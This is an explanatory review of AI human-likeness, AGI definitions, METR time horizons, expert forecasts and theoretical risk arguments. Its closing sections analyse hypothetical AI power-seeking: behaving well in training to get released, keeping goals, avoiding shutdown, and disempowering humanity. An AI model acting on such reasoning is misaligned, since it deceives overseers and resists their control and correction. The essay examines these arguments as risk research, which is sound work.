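Hasan and colleagues then used the score as a reward to train seven open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. People who chatted with the trained models found them human-like more often, while the models' performance on other benchmarks stayed much the same. The larger models didn't clearly gain more than the smaller ones. The final training run for all seven took only 48.5 hours of computing on specialised chips. A developer can therefore make a model's conversation more human-like with little computing and without making the model more capable.

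### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted a single model that could predict what people do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, with every choice each participant had made. The collection, called Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then created a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on these choices, using extra weights equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's.

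Each model's prediction score is the average of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. The table compares Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
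|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task, different number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur's score means it assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice people made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

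The other rows test Centaur on experiments that differ from its training data. The second keeps the same underlying task, a search for treasure, but people travel by magic carpet instead of spaceship. In the third, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown rewards. This was a fairly small change, because Psych-101 included some experiments with two options and some with more than three, though none with exactly three. The psychologists' model did badly there partly because its settings came from a two-option experiment. Logical reasoning was a harder test, because Binz and colleagues had left all such experiments out of the training data. Centaur still improved on Llama, but it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only about 19%. How good that is depends on how many answers were possible.

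Centaur can also generate its own behaviour. In a two-option gambling task, it earned about as much as people did and tried uncertain options about as often. Binz and colleagues note that many ordinary language models don't explore in this way. In another experiment, participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial player. Centaur predicted people correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player 35% of the time, and the original study found a similar gap in humans. Centaur therefore resembled people in its errors as well as its successes. But it was trained on human choices, including mistakes, so these results are weak evidence of how a model without that training would behave.

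### Whether Centaur explains anything

In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects to presenting Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. He calls it a path towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", meaning that its predictions may be accurate but don't reveal the mental process behind a person's choice. He also notes that an early version of the research made a stronger claim, which the team softened before publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that Centaur learned patterns specific to its dataset, and cites evidence that methods that aren't presented as explanations could match its results.

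As with the transformer that predicted orbits, Centaur's good predictions don't show that it has captured the cause of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues do have some evidence from inside the model, because Centaur's internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of 94 people doing a decision task. But this correlation, like a probe's result, can't show that Centaur and the brain work in the same way.

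Centaur can still help people find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team then replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting and trusting the best expert, which predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The new rule is an explanation that anyone can read and test, though nobody has shown that Centaur uses it.

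Predictions are weaker when a model has only a description of the person. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports some success in predicting people's reactions on social media, but notes that this may come from rich and biased text about people rather than from simulating how they decide. It also cites research in which models stereotyped the moral values of non-Western groups, overemphasising concerns common in the West.

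### Similar verdicts on news sources

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models' ratings of the credibility of news outlets with ratings by experts and by other people. The models often matched the experts, but two judges can agree for different reasons. In one experiment, which a member of the team describes in Scientific American, 50 people and the six models also had to justify their ratings.

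*The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, a paper from Sapienza University, concludes that the models may rely on associations between words where a human judge would reason from context or apply standards of good journalism. It reports that the models pick out keywords and other frequent signals. A model might rate an outlet as unreliable because words such as "conspiracy" often appear near its name. Its rating would match an expert's as long as other writers had already described the outlet correctly, but could fail for a new outlet. Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces checking.

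Their conclusion is more cautious than the university's summary, which treats it as established that the models used word associations. The caution is justified because a model's stated reasons may differ from the process behind its rating. The same may be true of people, who also judge unfamiliar newspapers by reputation. A better test would be to change the suspected cue, in the text or inside the model, and see whether the rating changes. Still, the result fits what Beger and colleagues found with grid puzzles, where models sometimes reached the right answer using rules that few people would use.

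### Seeing a mind behind fluent text

People readily attribute minds to things, so they are poor at distinguishing what a machine does from how it does it. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, conflict and fear. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review several explanations for this tendency. One is that humans live in groups and need to guess what others intend. Another is that evolution may have favoured people who see agents too often, because mistaking a rustling bush for a predator wastes only a moment, while missing a real predator can be fatal.

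Language strengthens the tendency to see a mind in a machine. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text on too little evidence, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know the text comes from a computer, as users of the early chatbot ELIZA did. Ordinary grammar may add to the effect, because a verb such as "says" suggests a speaker who means something.

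People often assume that a fluent system has understanding, concern or motives. This can lead them to trust a friendly model too much, or to take a threatening sentence as proof that the model wants to do harm. A friendly or threatening tone is not good evidence of what a model will do when it has access to, for example, a bank account.

The opposite mistake is to overlook an ability because it doesn't take a human form. A theorem prover that outputs equations gets little credit for reasoning, and a model that reasons in a strange shorthand may seem less capable than it is. People can also misjudge one another. Whenever GPT-4.5 won a game, the interrogator had mistaken a real person for a machine. Freire and colleagues warn that seeing human qualities in machines can lead to mechanomorphism, or seeing humans as machines. They don't claim that it is always wrong to attribute a mental capacity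 to a model, but they advise looking for evidence of each capacity separately.

### Whether more capable systems are more human-like

The evidence that models behave like people is strongest for short text conversations, where several models can pass for people when given suitable instructions. There is also good evidence that Centaur, which was trained to make human-like choices, does so. The evidence that models make the same errors as people is weaker. Models make human-looking mistakes when developers train or instruct them to, as in Centaur, the Turing test and Lake and Baroni's network, but their unprompted mistakes on grid puzzles often came from rules about digits and cells that people rarely mentioned. The evidence is weakest that models and people produce their behaviour by the same process.

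Greater ability seems to have helped models act human on request. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. But there is no sign of steady improvement since then. Among online participants, GPT-4.5 did 11 points better than Llama in the five-minute test, while the newer GPT-5 did only 4 points better in the 15-minute test. With about 150 games for each model, the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance. Comparing GPT-4.5's 73% with GPT-4o's 21% is also misleading, because GPT-4o had no persona. In an earlier two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time.

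On tasks with a right answer, greater ability can make behaviour less human. GPT-6 Astra, for example, played most levels of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than people did. A model that knows more than any person has more to hide in a Turing test. Developers who reward correct results give a model no reason to reach them the way people do, so a more general system will not necessarily be more human-like. How human it seems will depend largely on what its developers train it on and which character they ask it to play.

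## Claims that it has arrived, measured trends and expert forecasts

In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing tests). They were writing about the models of that winter, seven months before GPT-6 Astra.

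### The case that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think clear cases, such as people, are easy to recognise.

From there they use an inference to the best explanation. Someone who meets a new colleague doesn't examine her brain to find out whether she understands her work. They talk to her, watch her solve problems and conclude that she is intelligent, because nothing else explains what she does as well. Chen and colleagues want people to apply the same standard to machines. Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence:

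1. Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. Expert level: gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two. They did not require a machine to reach the third, because few people ever do.

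Much of their case concerns what general intelligence doesn't require. An intelligent system can make mistakes and lack some abilities, as people do. It doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. It doesn't need goals of its own either, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. They answer the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet would reject this point, because he defines intelligence as efficient learning.

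Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the article at length. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by reference to human tasks, but then call it biased towards humans to require a body. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks people do, a system without a body fails at least part of the definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but whether such a system meets the definition would then depend on which exceptions they allow.

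Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from right answers, since a large enough look-up table could give them all and nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything people know about a system, including how it came to exist. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but shouldn't trust that glance after learning that many people have been making convincing fake fruit.

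Maudlin is right that a model's origins matter, because they give people a reason to suspect that it is recalling answers. But they don't make the inference fail, since researchers can test that suspicion with unfamiliar puzzles or by changing the model's internal activity. Language models have passed many of these tests, which a look-up table would fail, though their results are uneven.

Vannacci (2026) replied in *AI and the human mind* that the known way models generate text sufficiently explains their behaviour, so nobody needs to infer understanding. But knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't explain why the tokens form a correct proof. Leon Bergen told Johnson that developers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

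The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question of whether machines have human-level intelligence than to the answer. It argues that human-level intelligence is a collection of different abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people associate with superintelligence and robots from films.

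### The reply, and the results since

The best-known reply is by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a letter they published in *Nature*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on tasks with intelligence. In their view, the term AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, and high benchmark scores don't establish such competence.

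One reason is that companies train models on the benchmarks themselves, or on very similar material. The reply cites research on medical models that remained accurate when a question lacked key information, but became unstable after small changes to the question. Another reason is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but few psychologists would call that flexible reasoning. The reply also notes that in the study of news ratings by Loru and colleagues, people often became less confident or withheld judgement when the evidence about an outlet was sparse or conflicting, while the models tended to give a confident verdict anyway.

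Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use economic evidence, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from it. This is the weakest part of the reply, because firms can be slow to use a capable technology and a definition based on cognition does not depend on profits. Marcus himself co-authored such a definition, which explicitly excludes economic value. The reply also gives too much weight to the Turing test, which is only the lowest of the three tiers.

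ARC-AGI-3 appeared a month after the *Nature* article, and the best models at first scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could finish. The harness was partly responsible for the low scores, but they are still hard to reconcile with the claim that those models could do almost all human cognitive tasks. Astra's results in September make the claim more plausible than it was when Chen and colleagues made it.

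According to the reply, models struggle with long tasks, and their solutions to Erdős problems came mainly from fast search and recombination of known techniques. Models have since become much better at long tasks, and if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, search through known techniques will be a less convincing explanation. The criticism that models are brittle has held up better, because GPT-5.2 lost accuracy when researchers replaced only the symbols in a puzzle. Marcus has also revised his views. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, gleem quotes him as saying that multiple reports suggest Astra is "a genuine advance". He felt vindicated by reports that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had recommended for years.

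No result would settle whether AGI must include autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count it as part of AGI, and Chen and colleagues don't. An obedient system that could answer every question would therefore satisfy only Chen and colleagues.

### Brockman, Huang and the AGI Society's comparison

After OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, then said AGI had arrived. Both men have a great deal of money at stake. AGI Society, a research association, pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

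The association therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Some of them are a long way from a benchmark of text questions:

- The coffee test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test is based on whether machines can do the jobs that people do.
- The Lovelace test asks for a creation that the machine's designers can't account for from its design.
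- Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

The comparison's only evidence on the Turing test and the Lovelace test comes from earlier GPT models. Astra's own results are mostly benchmark scores that OpenAI reported, such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through typed commands. It's hard to tell how close these put Astra to AGI without human scores on the same tasks. AGI Society concludes that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that they ever will. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, he says the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test.

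Huang's announcement is easy to accept if AGI is defined weakly enough. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, agrees with him because Forrester had already divided AGI into stages. In the first stage, a system works within a specific domain under close supervision and notices gaps in its knowledge but can't reliably fill them. By most other definitions, a system confined to one domain isn't general.

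Such announcements also have a long history. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines to soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. In 2023 Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such impressions with a score that measures AI against a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities to test, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which abilities tend to go together in people. Each ability is worth 10 points, so 100% means AGI.

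| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning comes closest to abstraction. It includes induction, which means finding the rule behind examples, and adaptation, which the testers measure with a card-sorting game. The player has to infer an unstated rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction and none for adaptation. Astra would probably do better, because it quickly works out the rules of unfamiliar games.

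The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep what it learned from experience. To test this, a tester might ask a model how a story it read yesterday ended, or have it format a balance sheet to a standard explained earlier in the week. Developers get round the problem by giving models more text to read at once, or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. An employee who forgot everything overnight could do a lot with good notes, but would spend longer rereading them each morning.

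This definition is based on human abilities but requires little human-like behaviour. It gives three of its 100 points for a natural voice and smooth conversation, and two for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. But a machine that reasoned better than any human would score below 100% if it couldn't keep a musical beat.

A person has to do the grading, and different graders can reach different totals. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. So no 2026 model had an official score under the best-known numerical definition of AGI shortly before Brockman and Huang announced that AGI was here.

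### What a single average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an average score can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten ability scores alongside the total. In their example, a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on long-term memory storage averages 90%, which sounds close to AGI, although the system can't remember anything from one day to the next.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the fault lies in the type of average used. The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten, so a high score in one ability can make up for a zero in another. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth therefore gets 0% instead of 90%.

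Both are cases of a more general formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores.
- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and lower values punish weaknesses more severely.

Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. His table lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, but the true figure is 0 because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. He gets 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. If that number were ten times smaller, the same scores would give about 13%.

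The geometric mean can also mislead in the other direction. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 54%. The ten separate scores describe the improvement better than either mean.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. He argues that memory should count for more than speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He suggests weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. In his example, though, memory storage gets only 7%, down from 10%. Those weights would raise GPT-5's score to about 64%, even though it can't retain what it learns.

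Reynolds's other proposal is more useful. He wants testers to retest the model after a delay, without giving it the earlier conversation. If a model scored 70% on reasoning one day and 30% on similar problems the next, the first score would be a poor measure of what it could do reliably.

Google DeepMind has also turned to cognitive abilities. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a framework for measuring progress and a public competition to build the tests it needs, citing a lack of empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. An older DeepMind scheme, included in AGI Society's survey, gives separate ratings for how many things a system can do and how well it does them.

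*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses a formal framework to argue that a system is general only relative to a particular distribution of tasks, meaning which tasks occur and how often. Good performance on one distribution doesn't guarantee good performance on another. A date for AGI therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress without defining AGI. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this form:

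P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.
- β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later updates give these estimates:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
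| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

In January METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of three months, a 20% reduction delays the trend by only about a month. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later estimated a doubling time of roughly four months.

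In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. When a model completes most of the tasks, the curve fitted to its results reaches 50% success beyond the longest ones, and a few successes or failures can move that point a long way.

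The trend therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed after the spring of 2026. Even the earlier data allow quite different forecasts. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, a model would reach that horizon in early 2027 if doubling took 89 days, in about May 2027 if it took four months, and in early 2028 if it took 196 days, the older rate. All three dates depend on the doubling continuing. A model that succeeded half the time on well-defined software tasks would also still be a long way from doing a person's job.

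### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasters have answered several different questions about when AGI will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predictions, and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Adam Khoja, who helped write the ten-ability definition, gave his own forecast alongside *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay he wrote with Hiscott.

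| Who, and when they answered | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Experts on the panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
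| Superforecasters on the panel, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Khoja, from October 2025 | A score of at least 95% on the ten abilities | End of 2028 |

The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80% likely. The experts' median date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by that year. The panel's demanding definition requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

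Khoja gives an 80% chance of reaching 95% by the end of 2030, and later said that newer models had made him more confident. His essay responds to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had said that AGI was about a decade away. The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in 2027. That forecast is about one occupation, though in the scenario these systems then speed up everything else. By contrast, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, though he doesn't deny that machines could get there by another route.

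### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The 2023 survey gives the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The second date in the table should therefore be no later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. Different expectations about technology can't easily explain the gap, because the researchers came from the same population and answered in the same month. People apparently imagine something different when they think about whole occupations instead of tasks.

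The effect is smaller on Metaculus, where largely similar crowds gave dates four years apart for two questions on the same day. The question with the later date has stricter requirements, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Different requirements probably also explain much of the gap between Khoja and the panel, because matching a well-educated adult on ten abilities is far easier than beating nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers at their jobs.

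When forecasters answer the same question, their remaining disagreement comes from different expectations. The panel's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, although individuals within each group may differ much more. LeCun and Khoja also differ in their expectations, since changing the definition wouldn't make LeCun think that language models lead to human-level intelligence. They disagree about whether methods that have worked so far will also provide things such as lasting memory. The surveys can't show exactly how much disagreement comes from definitions and how much from expectations, because they usually differ in population, date and wording at once.

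Expectations have also moved quickly, nearly always towards earlier dates. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than that of a similar survey the year before. Based on recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is some reason to distrust the later dates, but AI systems tend to do best on benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the earliest dates are right.

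### Estimates of catastrophe

In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

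The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about the risks of AI in a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT appeared. Its *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Both groups answered the same questions and had months to persuade one another, so different definitions of AGI can't explain the eightfold gap between their extinction estimates. The experts know more about the technology, but people who worry about AI may also be more likely to become experts on its dangers.

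These numbers are too unstable to treat as measurements. Some researchers who took the 2023 survey were asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, twice the median for the more general question. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total, but naming the cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

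## Theoretical arguments on whether general intelligence would be dangerous

Surveys record how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but they don't explain why anyone expects one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the reasoning in six premises about the period up to 2070. Each one assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at some of the work that brings power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and they will understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
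2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but that look good enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, which Carlsmith sets at more than a trillion dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
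6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Abstract thought matters to this argument in three ways. To plan in a situation nobody prepared it for, a system has to apply what it learned elsewhere, and it needs a model of the world that includes itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that some systems would have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Without that knowledge, a system could hardly use good behavior in training as a way to get released.

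A system may fail to carry its goal from training into new settings. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also came to value the keys themselves, so in a place full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Better abstraction might prevent this mistake, because a system that understood the point of the task would be less likely to mistake the keys for the goal. But better abstraction would also make the system better at planning, so it could raise or lower the risk of losing control.

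None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions human-like behaviour. They don't strictly require AGI either, because a system could meet his description while being worse than people at many tasks. A system that only answered questions could count as AGI for Chen and colleagues, but it wouldn't meet Carlsmith's description because it wouldn't carry out plans.

### Whether great intelligence brings good goals

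Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine need not be wise, although people often expect it to be. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have this skill to a superhuman degree and use it only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

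The thesis is partly a warning against expecting machines to resemble people. Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant alien insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that an insect from another planet would share human tastes. Bostrom points out that an alien would probably care about things such as food, injury or offspring because it evolved, while a machine need not care about any of them.

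Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination may be very unlikely. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers it a fair objection that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a desire picked at random from all possible ones.

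*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects as highly unrealistic the best-known story about orthogonality, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips. It argues that evolved intelligence is never neutral, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This doesn't show that a machine with a different origin must have sensible values. But it is a good reason not to assume that developers can change a machine's goals without affecting its intelligence, and in a language model the same training shapes both.

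### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about ethics. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one already has. Müller and Cannon conclude that a machine with general intelligence could also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing. Häggström (2021) sets out their objection and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

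Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume that the machine could reason about how to achieve its goal but not about ethics. People who worry about AI readily imagine it reasoning that it can't win if someone turns it off, or even that killing everyone would improve its chances. They never seem to imagine it reasoning that killing everyone would be bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

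Häggström agrees that the machine could consider such thoughts, but not that they would change its goal. The machine needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and its only standard is its present goal. If a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it would nearly always keep the goal it had.

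He gives an exception in which a more powerful machine orders the paperclip maker to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the stronger machine will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. Changing its goal is then the best way to get paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases like this to refute a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, under which nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. These cases don't refute the weaker version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment.

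Others doubt that rational agents have to protect their goals at all. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has that goal. This may show that giving up a goal isn't irrational, but an agent that wants to make paperclips could still foresee that keeping this goal would lead to more paperclips.

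Müller and Cannon could also defend their position by appealing to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Häggström points out that this defence would also require that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover these truths, and that knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a machine might conclude that it should replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

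Müller and Cannon are right that abstract thought would let a machine question its goals, but as Häggström replies, this ability wouldn't give it a reason to change them. His reply works best for a machine with one clear, permanent goal, and he admits that it is somewhat circular because it assumes such goals are possible. Nobody has shown that today's language models have such a goal. A system with several vague or conflicting goals might well revise some of them, which could be better or worse for people.

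### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

If a machine could have almost any goal, it might seem impossible to predict what it would do. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would nonetheless tend to share certain "basic drives". Bostrom developed this into the claim of instrumental convergence, which says that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. He lists five:

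- staying in operation, because an agent that no longer exists can't work towards its goal;
- keeping its present goals, because an agent with different goals would stop working towards them;
- becoming more intelligent;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He says people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most other things they want. Similarly, a machine with no fear of death could still avoid shutdown because it had work to finish.

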